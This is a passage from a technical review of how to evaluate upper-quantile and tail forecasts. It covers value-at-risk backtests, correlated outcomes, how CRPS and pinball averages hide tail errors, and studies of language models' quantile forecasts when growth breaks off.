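Kratz and colleagues also tested four forecasting methods on daily S&P 500 losses from 1976 to 2015, dividing the 10,091 trading days into ten four-year periods. They compared an eight-level Nass test with a one-sided binomial test at the 99th percentile.

The GARCH model with normal shocks shows how an error can grow towards the end of the tail. Calibrated forecasts would have put about 32 losses in each of the eight cells above the 97.5th percentile. From the lowest cell to the highest, the observed counts were 29, 31, 28, 32, 35, 46, 46 and 107. The first five counts are close to the expected number, while the last, for losses above the 99.69th percentile, is more than three times that number. An evaluator could see this pattern clearly only because the record was so long. In the period from 2000 to 2003 alone, the highest cell held six losses against an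 expected three, and neither test rejected the model.

The two tests mostly agreed. Both rejected historical simulation in four of the ten periods and the normal GARCH model in seven. They differed on the GARCH model with Student t shocks in 2008–2011, which includes the financial crisis. Losses exceeded that model's 99th percentile 15 times, where ten were expected. The binomial test narrowly failed to reject the model, while the joint test clearly rejected it. But 48 losses exceeded the model's 97.5th percentile, where 25 were expected, so a simple count at that level would also have exposed the problem. The real data therefore support the joint test less strongly than the simulations do.

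Joint tests can also miss sizeable errors. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Value-at-Risk Forecasts* (Leccadito, Boffelli and Urga, 2013) gives an invented record of 500 days in which losses exceed the forecast 95th percentile 21 times, the 97.5th 11 times and the 99th eight times, which is 60% more than the expected five. A joint likelihood ratio test of all three levels gives a p-value of 0.13 and does not reject the forecasts.

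### Choosing weights for the levels

Gordy and McNeil place single-level and joint tests in one family in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*. Their spectral tests give each outcome a score that depends on which quantiles it exceeds:

Wₜ = Σ γᵢ × 1{PITₜ ≥ αᵢ}

The αᵢ are the quantile levels and the γᵢ are weights the evaluator chooses. Putting all the weight on 0.99 gives the usual count of exceedances. The evaluator can also spread the weight continuously over a range of levels, or calculate several scores with different weights and test them jointly. Pearson's multinomial test is a special case of this joint test.

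For a single score, the test compares its average over n forecasts, W̄, with the mean μ and standard deviation σ that Wₜ would have if the forecasts were calibrated:

Z = √n × (W̄ − μ) / σ

Suppose 33 of 1,000 outcomes exceed the 97.5th percentile and 15 of those also exceed the 99th, when the expected counts are 25 and 10. Tested separately, the two counts give Z values of 1.62 and 1.59, both just below the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.645. With a weight of 1 on each level, μ is 0.035 and σ is 0.232, and the combined Z is 1.77. The combined test rejects the forecasts because both counts are higher than expected.

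This extra power comes with a less specific result. A rejection at the 99th percentile concerns that quantile alone, while a rejection by a weighted test means only that something is wrong in the range the test covers. Since 2013, banks in the United States have had to report a PIT value for each trading day, so their regulators can test any level. Gordy and McNeil applied their tests to ten bank portfolios and found that for some, the result depended materially on the weights. An evaluator should therefore choose the weights before looking at the outcomes, because it would otherwise be easy to pick weights that give a preferred answer.

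### Correlated questions and overlapping horizons

The binomial calculations assume independent exceedances. As in the forecasting tournaments, outcomes that share a cause provide less evidence than their number suggests. When every pair of exceedance indicators has the same correlation ρ, the effective number of forecasts is

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this correction to Kish's work of 1965. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies it to repeated answers from a language model and notes that the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. If the correlation ρ is only 0.01, 1,000 forecasts are equivalent to 91 independent ones, and 10,000 are equivalent to 99. Adding more forecasts cannot raise the effective number above 100, but detecting a doubled rate at the 99th percentile takes 790 independent forecasts.

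Correlation is often confined to groups of related questions. Suppose an evaluator has 800 forecasts on 40 unrelated topics, with 20 questions on each, and the correlation within a topic is 0.3. The variance of the exceedance rate is then 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times what the binomial formula gives, so the 800 forecasts are equivalent to about 119 independent ones. At the 95th percentile, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points instead of 0.8.

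An election is a simple example of a shared cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a forecaster in 2023 who must answer many questions about United States politics in 2025 and thinks each side is equally likely to win the presidency. If the forecaster assumes one winner and bases every answer on that guess, they have a 50% chance of an excellent score across the whole set, and a much better chance of topping a ranking than calibrated answers would give them. The example concerns benchmark scores, but quantile forecasts have the same weakness. If policy after the election drives a hundred economic outcomes, most of them may exceed their 90th percentiles together or none may, and neither result gives much evidence about the forecaster's calibration.

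Overlapping forecast periods can have a similar effect. A forecaster who each day predicts the total loss over the next ten trading days makes 250 forecasts a year, but the year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods. Consecutive outcomes share nine of their ten days, so one very bad day can cause up to ten exceedances in a row. The Basel tests use one-day losses, which avoids this overlap, although the Committee's stated reason is that banks change their positions over longer periods.

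Overlap between forecast periods does not always reduce the effective sample size much, so evaluators should measure the correlation between errors. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) examines 61 weather forecasts that look 35 days ahead and start six days apart. Their periods overlap heavily, but each forecast concerns conditions at a single time instead of a total over the whole period. The correlation (r) between the errors of successive forecasts was only 0.08. Under the standard correction for a series of this kind, n × (1 − r)/(1 + r), the 61 forecasts are equivalent to about 52 independent ones. The small number of forecasts limits evaluation of the upper quantiles much more than the overlap does, since even 61 independent forecasts would be expected to produce fewer than one outcome above the 99th percentile.

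## How averages over quantile levels conceal the tail

Evaluators often reduce a long record to one number by averaging over quantile levels. They may average pinball losses, as the CRPS does, or the gaps between nominal and observed rates. The upper quantiles contribute little to either average, so a forecaster can get them badly wrong and still score well.

### Pinball loss at each level

Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. The pinball loss of a stated quantile q can be rewritten as

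L(q, y) = max(q − y, 0) + τ × (y − q)

The first term averages q × Φ(q) + φ(q), where φ is the standard normal density, and the second averages −τ × q. The expected loss is therefore

E[L(q, Y)] = φ(q) + q × (Φ(q) − τ)

If q is the true quantile, Φ(q) equals τ and the second term is zero. A perfect forecaster's expected loss is then the height of the bell curve at q, and that height falls quickly towards the tail.

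| Quantile level (τ) | True quantile | Expected loss of a perfect forecaster | Relative to the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.399 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.318 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 0.175 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 0.103 | 26% |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.027 | 7% |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 0.003 | 0.8% |

Levels between the 25th and 75th percentiles account for 66% of the quantile loss averaged over all levels. Levels above the 95th percentile account for 1.0%, and levels above the 99th for only 0.05%. The same shares apply to the CRPS.

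If the forecaster states the 95th percentile, 1.64, as the 99th, outcomes exceed it five times as often as they should, and the expected loss at that level rises from 0.027 to 0.037. Stating the median 0.23 standard deviations too high adds the same amount to the loss at the median, and 41% of outcomes then exceed it instead of 50%. Either error raises a perfect forecaster's average score over the 23 levels used in FluSight by 0.18%, though few planners would consider the two equally serious.

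Heavy tails increase the contribution of the upper levels to the average loss, but that contribution remains small. If outcomes follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a perfect forecaster's loss at the 99th percentile is 13% of the loss at the median. The normal forecast with the same quartiles puts the 99.9th percentile at 3.5 instead of 10.2, yet its expected CRPS is only 0.5% higher than a perfect forecaster's.

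### Average coverage error

Pinball loss also mixes calibration with sharpness, so some evaluators prefer to measure calibration separately. The usual summary, here called the average coverage error, is

(1/Q) × Σ |share of outcomes at or below the stated quantile − τ|

where the sum runs over Q quantile levels. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used it to compare five pre-trained time-series models with two older methods, taking the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

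In their results for blood glucose readings, an evaluator who relied on pinball loss alone would have chosen the method with the worst calibration of the seven. ARIMA, a classical statistical method, had the lowest total pinball loss, at 56.3 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the outcomes, compared with 56.6 for the pre-trained model TiRex. But ARIMA's intervals were much too wide, which gave it an average coverage error of 0.141, compared with 0.031 for TiRex.

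The average coverage error still gives the tail little weight, since it measures gaps in percentage points. Suppose an evaluator uses 13 levels and a forecaster is calibrated at all of them except the 99th percentile, which 5% of outcomes exceed. The average error is 0.04/13, or about 0.003. A forecaster whose only fault is that 46% of outcomes exceed the median gets the same average error. A 99th percentile that is set too high is even harder to detect, because the error at that level is only 0.01 even if no outcome exceeds it.

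Adler and colleagues suggest, as a loose guide, that an average error below 0.05 indicates good calibration. That threshold may be reasonable for nine central levels, but at the 99th percentile an error of 0.05 would mean 6% of outcomes exceed the stated value instead of 1%.

Adler and colleagues also report a tail measure that uses only the 10th and 90th percentiles. On this measure, models that were neither overconfident nor underconfident had smaller errors than on the full set of levels, while YingLong, whose intervals were often too narrow, did relatively worse. This "tail" still includes one outcome in ten on each side. They recommend using more extreme levels in future work, such as 0.001 and 0.999.

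### Calibration errors from the median to the 99th percentile

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates 14 pre-trained models on 55 datasets from the GIFT-Eval benchmark, using quantile levels 0.1 to 0.9 for its main results. An additional analysis extends the range to 0.01 and 0.99, but only for four models on 42 datasets. Each of the four produces a distribution differently: Moirai-Base predicts the parameters of a density, Chronos-2 predicts quantiles, Chronos-T5-Small assigns probabilities to ranges of values, and Sundial generates random future paths.

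The table gives their average absolute errors in percentage points.

| Quantile level (τ) | Nominal share of outcomes beyond the quantile | Moirai-Base | Chronos-2 | Chronos-T5-Small | Sundial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% (below) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 8.7 | 10.2 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| 0.90 | 10% (above) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 10.4 | 19.3 |
| 0.95 | 5% (above) | 2.7 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 18.3 |
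| 0.99 | 1% (above) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 12.8 |

The study reports that errors shrink towards the tails for the two better models and remain severe for the other two, and concludes that findings from the central levels carry over to the tails. The table supports this for ranking, since Moirai-Base and Chronos-2 are better than the other two at every level shown. But the median alone would understate the size of the difference. Sundial's error is 1.4 times that of Moirai-Base at the median and 14 times at the 99th percentile.

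The table does not show that the two better models are well calibrated in the tails. An error of 1.0 percentage points at the 1st percentile is about a tenth of the 10.2-point error at the median, but it equals the entire nominal probability. It means that either twice as many outcomes fall below the quantile as should, or none do. Relative to the nominal tail probability, Chronos-2's error grows from 20% at the median to 46% at the 90th percentile and 110% at the 99th.

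Absolute errors don't show whether outcomes exceeded a quantile too often or too rarely. At the 99th percentile, however, too few exceedances can produce an error of at most 1.0 points, so Chronos-2's average error of 1.1 means that in some cases more than 2% of outcomes exceeded its 99th percentile. Meyer and colleagues reported the direction and found an exceedance rate of 1.6% for this model on 12 GIFT-Eval tasks.

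Chance also accounts for part of these small errors. The study measures errors separately for each forecast step, and some datasets may have little more than the required minimum of 50 forecasts. With 50 independent outcomes, even a perfectly calibrated 99th percentile would have an average absolute error of 1.2 points. The better models could therefore have anything from good calibration to a substantial relative error. Errors of 6.6 and 12.8 points are far too large to be due to chance.

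An experiment with recalibration shows how checking only the central levels can hide a worsening tail. Isotonic recalibration relabels a model's quantiles according to its past record, so that a stated 90th percentile becomes the 85th if 85% of earlier outcomes fell at or below it. Fitting this correction only at levels 0.1 to 0.9 reduced the average error at those levels from 9.1 to 4.7 points, but raised the error at the 99th percentile from 5.3 to 10.6 points, because the method gave every quantile above the 90th the same new label. Fitting it at all 13 levels reduced the error at the 99th percentile to 1.7 points.

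Averaging over forecast steps and predicted values hides further errors. Measuring each forecast step separately, rather than pooling them, raised the measured average coverage error by 40%. Grouping forecasts by predicted value revealed more errors. On a set of Seattle traffic speeds, Chronos-T5-Small looked well calibrated overall, but when it predicted congestion, 29% of speeds exceeded its 90th percentile instead of 10%. Opposite errors at higher predicted speeds offset these in the overall average. Applying the same relabelling to all forecasts barely reduced this pattern, because it moves the quantiles for congested and free-flowing traffic in the same direction.

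### Why an expected score can't identify the type of tail

There is a limit to what any average score can reveal, even one that gives the tail more weight. Suppose again that outcomes follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. A forecaster states this distribution correctly up to the 99.9th percentile, 10.2, and declares anything higher impossible. Yet the forecast's expected CRPS is less than three parts in a million worse than a perfect forecaster's. Moving the cut-off further out makes the difference as small as one likes.

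Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, proved this more generally for the CRPS, including versions that give extra weight to high values. For any true distribution, there is a forecast with a different kind of tail whose expected score is almost the same as that of the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, extended the result to every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores.

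Their proof mixes two distributions. Let G be the true distribution, let F have a heavier tail, and let the forecaster state

F_λ = λ × F + (1 − λ) × G

for some small λ. Far enough out, the mixture's tail is that of F multiplied by λ, so if F has a power-law tail and G a lighter one, the mixture has exactly the tail index of F. Write S(A, B) for the expected score of forecast A when outcomes follow B, with lower scores better. Then

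S(F_λ, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ / (1 − λ)] × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

This holds because, under a proper score, the distribution that generates the outcomes is a best forecast, whether that distribution is F or F_λ. The right-hand side goes to zero as λ does, but the tail index stays wrong however small λ becomes.

If G is standard normal, F is the Student t distribution and λ is 1%, the mixture puts the probability of an outcome above 8 at about 1 in 49,000, when the true probability is 1 in 1.6 quadrillion. Yet the expected CRPS rises by less than two parts in a million.

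The theorem implies that a forecast's expected score can be arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution even when its tail is of the wrong type. Some forecasts with bad tails still score poorly. With a strictly proper score, the true distribution has the best expected score, and a forecast that halves the spread scores clearly worse.

The theorem also doesn't rule out scoring a fixed quantile such as the 99th. The expected pinball loss at τ = 0.99 is lowest at the true 99th percentile, and a large error there raises it. In the mixture above, the stated 99th percentile is 2.34 instead of 2.33, so the wrong tail type barely affects a planner who uses that level. Brehmer and Strokorb similarly distinguish high quantiles and expected shortfall from the tail index, which is a more extreme property. Suitable scores exist for the first two, although expected shortfall has to be scored jointly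 with value-at-risk. The theorem matters most to someone who intends to extrapolate well beyond the levels they have checked.

A forecast can also have the right type of tail but the wrong quantiles. In a simulation by Taillardat and colleagues, outcomes followed an exponential distribution whose scale changed every round. An "extremist" forecaster knew the scale but overstated it by 80%, while a climatological forecaster always stated the long-run distribution, which has a power-law tail. The extremist's average CRPS was 23% higher than that of an ideal forecaster, and the climatological forecaster's was 14% higher. Taillardat and colleagues regard this ranking as a defect because the extremist had the right type of tail. But a heavy penalty is reasonable if a planner uses the forecast's 99th percentile to set reserves. Only 0.025% of outcomes would exceed the extremist's 99th percentile,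 so the planner would hold 80% more than necessary.

### Weighted scores

Gneiting and Ranjan described two ways of focusing the CRPS on part of the distribution in 2011. The threshold-weighted version gives each possible outcome value x a weight w(x):

∫ w(x) × (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

If the weight w(x) is 1 above a threshold u and 0 below it, the score depends only on the forecast probabilities for values above u. At any single x, the squared term is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at or below x. The CRPS integrates these scores over all x, so a forecaster can do better than a rival on the Brier score at one threshold and worse on the CRPS.

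The quantile-weighted version gives each level τ a weight v(τ):

2 × ∫ v(τ) × L_τ(F⁻¹(τ), y) dτ

where L_τ is the pinball loss at level τ. A constant weight of 1 gives the ordinary CRPS, and putting all the weight on one level gives the pinball loss at that level. Both versions remain proper as long as the weights do not depend on the forecast or the outcome.

Threshold weights suit a planner with a fixed critical value, such as the height of a flood wall, while quantile weights suit one who has fixed the acceptable risk and wants to know how high to build. The gain depends heavily on the weights chosen. For normal outcomes, using v(τ) = τ², which gives more weight to higher quantile levels, raises the share of a perfect forecaster's score that comes from levels above the 95th percentile from 1% to only about 3%.

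The next table shows how much worse the expected score of the earlier normal forecast is than a perfect forecaster's. The normal forecast matches the quartiles of a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

| Score | Increase over a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.5% |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, values above the true 95th percentile | 1.4% |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, values above the true 99th percentile | 0.4% |
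| Pinball loss at the 95th percentile | 3.4% |
| Pinball loss at the 99th percentile | 28% |
| Pinball loss at the 99.9th percentile | 178% |

Raising the threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile makes the relative difference smaller. The forecaster's extra penalty depends on the squared gap between two small probabilities, while a perfect forecaster's score is roughly proportional to the probability itself, so the penalty shrinks faster as the threshold rises. Pinball loss instead measures the error in units of the outcome, and the distance between the stated and true quantiles grows towards the tail.

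A larger expected difference may be no easier to detect. At the 99.9th percentile, the average loss in a short record depends on whether one or two extreme outcomes happened to occur. Brehmer and Strokorb caution that highly variable scores can make practical sample sizes too small to compare forecasters. Weighting removes the influence of the centre but does not increase the number of observations in the tail.

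### Evaluating the tail index from the largest outcomes

Some users must extrapolate beyond any quantile that the data can test, so they need the tail index itself, and small errors in it matter. Taillardat and colleagues describe two distributions with the same median, 1, and tail indices of 1 and about 0.91. If these were yearly water levels in metres, the level with a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year would be 99 metres for the first distribution and 138 metres for the second.

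Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, propose a way around the theorem. Instead of scoring the forecast distribution on every outcome, they score only its implied tail on the largest outcomes:

1. Sort the n outcomes and select the k largest.
2. Divide each of these by the next largest outcome, which serves as the threshold.
3. Score each candidate tail index α on the resulting ratios.

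If the tail follows a power law with tail index α, the probability that a ratio exceeds x is approximately x^(−α). A ratio r then contributes ln α − (α + 1) × ln r to the logarithmic score, where higher is better. The best-scoring α is 1 divided by the average logarithm of the ratios, which is the Hill estimator. For example, if the five largest losses are 11, 13, 16, 20 and 35 and the sixth is 10, dividing the five by the sixth gives ratios with an average logarithm of 0.555, so the estimated tail index is 1.8.

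The threshold has to rise as the sample grows. With a fixed threshold, as in a weighted CRPS, the score always evaluates the same part of the distribution, where the tail may not have reached its final shape. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger prove that their average score identifies the correct tail index in the limit if k, the number of observations above the threshold, grows without bound but shrinks to zero as a share of the sample size n.

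Their simulations suggest that this requires a lot of data. They used the score to choose among tail indices of 1.25, 1, 0.83 and 0.67, where the true index was 1. With 1,000 outcomes, the true index did not reliably score best. With 100,000 outcomes from a Fréchet distribution, it scored best in all 100 samples, whatever share of the outcomes they used. For a Burr distribution, which approaches its power law more slowly, 100,000 outcomes were enough only when they restricted the score to outcomes far into the tail.

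They also applied the method to 1,340 car-injury insurance claims. Tail indices of 1 and 1.25 tied for the best score. The tie leaves considerable uncertainty about the tail, because an index of 1 puts the 99.9th percentile at 10 times the 99th, while an index of 1.25 puts it at 6.3 times. For claims without a lawyer, an index of 2 scored best, which indicates a lighter tail.

The method is also hard to apply to ordinary forecast records because its theory assumes that all outcomes come independently from one distribution, whereas a useful forecast changes with conditions. The method still worked with large samples in simulations where the scale varied by a factor of up to two and the tail index stayed fixed, but the proofs do not cover this case. A score for the tail index also ignores the level of the quantiles, so two forecasters with the same index receive the same score even if one puts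 the 99th percentile twice as high as the other. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger offer a version that includes such differences by scoring the forecast distribution above the threshold instead of its limiting power law. They describe their approach as complementary to tail calibration, which checks how well forecasts predict both how often outcomes exceed a high threshold and by how much.

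## Language models' upper quantiles when growth may break off

General-purpose language models can produce quantiles when a user asks for them in words, although most of their training has nothing to do with forecasting. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested how good these quantiles are when a quantity has been growing fast and its growth may stop. At long horizons, the more capable models scored worse, and most of the difference came from the 90th percentile.

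Their study covers 29 models from seven companies, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. Each model forecast the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of every outcome. Merrill and colleagues took each model's capability from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. They then computed the rank correlation between capability and average forecasting score, setting the sign so that a positive correlation means more capable models forecast better.

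### A simulated strategy game

The first test used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations compete for land, technology and wealth. Computer players played each game to turn 60. The language model then forecast six quantities, 30 to 210 turns ahead, from a written report on the world and its history. The games were newly generated, so the outcomes could not have been in any model's training data.

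At 30 turns, the correlation between capability and CRPS performance was +0.67. At 210 turns it was −0.42, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. The correlation at 210 turns was negative for the four quantities that can collapse, which are a civilization's treasury, territory, population and number of cities. It was positive for the number of technologies, which cannot fall, and for the overall score. Only the result for the treasury was statistically significant on its own. Merrill and colleagues put the probability of this split arising by chance at 1 in 64, but they concede in an appendix that the six results are not independent, so the true probability is higher.

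They computed the pinball loss at each level for the four quantities that can collapse. At the 90th percentile, the correlation fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while at the 10th it stayed flat. They attribute this to stronger models detecting growth more reliably and projecting it further, which raises the upper quantiles but not the lowest one. If a war or a collapse then ends the growth, the 90th percentile is far above the outcome.

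Compound growth makes such errors very large. In one sample report, a treasury rose from 148 to 279 gold between turns 40 and 60. At the same rate, it would reach about 217,000 after another 210 turns. If the treasury ends at 500, a 90th percentile forecast of 217,000 has a pinball loss of about 21,700, while a forecast of 1,000 has a loss of 50.

### The opposite verdict from the Brier score

The Brier score, the squared error of a stated probability, evaluates a forecast at only one threshold. Merrill and colleagues used the same five quantiles to calculate the probability each forecast gave to an outcome above the median result across games. For the four quantities that can collapse, across all horizons, more capable models tended to perform better on the Brier score (correlation +0.50) but worse on CRPS (−0.51). The Brier correlation was +0.45 on yes-or-no questions that the models answered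 separately.

The two scores can disagree because a Brier score at one threshold cannot exceed 1, whereas the CRPS has no upper limit. Suppose the threshold is 1,000, which is below a forecaster's 75th percentile. Raising the 90th percentile from 5,000 to 5 million doesn't change the probability of passing 1,000, so the Brier score stays the same. But if the outcome is 1,500, the pinball loss at the 90th percentile rises from 350 to almost 500,000. Upper quantiles usually contribute little to the CRPS, but not when a stated value is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

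Merrill and colleagues conclude that models can do well on benchmarks of yes-or-no questions while their distributions get worse. They recommend using the CRPS or another score that covers the whole tail, or else Brier scores at a range of high thresholds. Their own data cast doubt on using Brier scores this way. For measles forecasts 16 weeks ahead, they computed Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Capability correlated positively with performance at all nine (+0.28 to +0.55) but negatively with performance on the CRPS (−0.40). Since the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold, the stronger models' losses probably came from values higher than nearly all real outbreaks. An evaluator would have needed thresholds in that range to detect them.

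### Epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

A strategy game is too complex to show what causes the reversal, so Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics. Infections grew roughly exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission by 30 to 70%. The models received the first 60 days as an unlabeled list of numbers, and the measure took effect between days 70 and 149. In a control experiment, the series grew in a straight line and then dropped.

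They also collected real series, again without telling the models what the numbers were.

| Series | Forecast horizon | Correlation of capability with CRPS performance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | up to 210 days | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Linear growth with a drop | up to 210 days | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | up to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
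| House prices, 19 US metropolitan areas | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Measles, US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

A drop alone did not produce the reversal, since the correlation was +0.70 even when the linear series fell permanently. Merrill and colleagues attribute the effect to the combination of accelerating growth and a break. They did not test accelerating growth that continues, so the experiment does not show how much the break matters. Stronger models might extrapolate too steeply even without a break.

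The correlation changed with horizon for measles as it did in the game. It was +0.64 two weeks ahead, near zero at eight weeks and negative from 12 weeks. At the 90th percentile, it fell from +0.63 at two weeks to −0.44 at 16 weeks.

Influenza did not show the reversal. The correlation was +0.14 for 50 recent series from US surveillance and +0.22 for explosive epidemics between 1919 and 1951, and neither differed significantly from zero. Merrill and colleagues had specified accelerating growth with a possible break as the trigger before testing either disease, and they attribute the result to influenza's milder surges. Even the most explosive historical epidemics overshot by a median factor of only three. This is evidence against an effect common to all disease data, but the historical test included only seven models and could have missed even a strong correlation.

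Telling the models what the data represented helped in some cases. When the prompt named the country and the start date, the COVID-19 correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the domain weakened the effect for house prices, measles and the simulated epidemics, but not for hyperinflation. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the hyperinflation result, because four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly about the 12 episodes. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times the eventual value.

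### Too low in most cases, far too high in some

These results suggest that the upper quantiles were generally too high, but the exceedance rates that Merrill and colleagues report in an appendix suggest the opposite. The table gives averages over the models, and the game results are for the four quantities that can collapse.

| Forecast quantile | Nominal exceedance rate | Game, 210 turns ahead | Measles, 16 weeks ahead |
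|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | 56% | 90% |
| 90th percentile | 10% | 39% | 79% |

Outcomes exceeded the models' 90th percentile four to eight times as often as they should have. In both cases, the share of outcomes below the 90th percentile had a correlation of about +0.5 with model capability, so more capable models had better-calibrated upper quantiles, even though their scores were worse.

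An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a cautious forecaster sets the 90th percentile 1,000 cases below the outcome in each of ten outbreaks, for a pinball loss of 900 each time. A bolder forecaster sets it only 500 cases below the outcome in eight outbreaks but 100,000 above it in the other two. The bolder forecaster's exceedance rate is 80% rather than 100%, which is closer to the nominal 10%, but the average loss is 2,360 because of the two large overshoots.

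Merrill and colleagues give a similar explanation, that higher upper quantiles help in the rare cases where outcomes reach the tail but do more harm in the common cases where outcomes stay near the median. This explanation does not fit the measles forecasts, where nearly four in five outcomes exceeded the 90th percentile. Large overshoots must have been in the minority there, and a planner who relied on a typical forecast would have prepared for too few measles cases.

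The measles forecasts also fail at the median, and an ordinary median check exposes the problem because 90% of outcomes exceed it. The game forecasts are closer to having a roughly correct median and a bad upper quantile, since 56% of outcomes exceed the median and 39% exceed the upper quantile.

The game average may also combine opposite errors. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a June workshop paper on the same benchmark, reports that about half of treasury outcomes fell below the stated 10th percentile at the longest horizons, so the treasury forecasts were plainly too high. Treasuries had fallen more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the worlds, while territory, population and cities declined in only 35 to 48%. Pooling all four quantities can therefore hide overly high treasury forecasts behind low forecasts of the other three.

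### How far the correlations can be trusted

A rank correlation shows whether stronger models tend to score worse than weaker ones, but not how much worse, or whether any model is calibrated. Its value also depends on which models the study includes. Ten of the models came from OpenAI, and several were variants of one release. To check whether this affected the result, Merrill and colleagues drew one model at random from each of 16 release families, 10,000 times. The correlation was negative in every draw, for the game at 210 turns and for measles at 16 weeks. It also stayed negative when they left out any one company's models, but without the three Mistral models the measles correlation shrank from −0.40 to −0.20 and was no longer significant.

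The size of the largest errors is a more serious problem. When scores are in raw units, a few series can determine a model's average. On the measles data, the Mistral models had an average CRPS of around 400 cases, while several other models averaged more than 100,000. With 1,339 series, a single score of 134 million would be enough to push the average above 100,000.

A separate experiment by Merrill and colleagues shows this. They compared four versions of Llama 3.1, the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models, each before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Each model continued 100 simulated epidemics ten times, and the spread of the continuations served as its forecast. The table gives the CRPS for forecasts 210 days ahead. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest scores.

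| Llama 3.1 version | Median | Trimmed mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before assistant training | 190 | 3,100 | 26,000 |
| 70 billion, after | 230 | 1.1 million | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 405 billion, before | 680 | 67,000 | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 405 billion, after | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁵⁴ |

No simulated population had more than a million people, so the means reflect a few absurd continuations. Assistant training hardly changed the smaller model's score on the typical series, but made it at least ten times worse on 41% of the series. The larger model's score on the typical series also got worse. Paired rank tests, which extreme values can't dominate, confirmed that both greater size and assistant training worsened the forecasts. No series in the linear control had a tenfold increase in score at this horizon. The experiment is evidence that the effect is real, but it measures sampled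 continuations instead of stated quantiles.

Adjusting for scale did not remove the effect in the main study. With normalised scores, the correlation in the game was still −0.49 for the four quantities that can collapse, and the hyperinflation scores were already normalised. But dividing by the scale of a series doesn't help much if a forecast is a million times too high.

The choice of series also limits the conclusions. Merrill and colleagues chose COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation because a reversal had already occurred in each, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often models fail in ordinary use. For an unselected case they rely on measles, where they included every usable season and state in a 35-year period. But the measles forecasts also start before a peak that the researchers located using the full season, so growth was certain to end.

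These results only cover levels up to the 90th percentile. A model that badly overshoots there may do even worse at the 99th, but the study did not collect forecasts at that level.

### Later models in the same game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026), a larger study, did not reproduce the negative correlation. It tested 24 models, including the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers continued each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times from turn 60 to compare forecasts with a distribution of outcomes instead of a single result. Across 300 questions, capability correlated at +0.59 with CRPS performance, and the correlation was positive at every horizon. It was +0.82 in simulations of a city and +0.75 in simulations of epidemics.

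This is not a clean refutation, because much else had changed. The longest horizon was 150 turns instead of 210. The new questions on numerical quantities left out the treasury, which had the strongest negative correlation in May, and added others such as the number of captured cities. The scores were normalised for each kind of question. In the epidemic simulation, models received enough information to run the standard epidemic equations, whereas the earlier simulated epidemics were presented as unlabelled numbers. Any of these changes, or the newer models, could account for the different sign.

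The upper quantiles were still poor. On average, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56 to 69% of the time, depending on the horizon, instead of at most 25%. Intervals from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained between 22% and 77% of outcomes, depending on the model. No model beat a simple method that added the changes seen in the other games to the current value, although the models had not seen those games. The direction of the error also varied by question. For the number of wonders built worldwide, outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile only 8% of the time at 150 turns.

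Lee and colleagues also returned to the 1,339 measles series. At 20 weeks, outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time on average, and all 28 models had a rate above the 25% expected from calibrated forecasts. On a smaller matched set, labelling the series raised the rate from 86% to 92%. In the May study, naming the domain had weakened the negative correlation between capability and score. That correlation can therefore improve while calibration gets worse, which can be seen only in the exceedance rate.

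### Intervals for questions from the news

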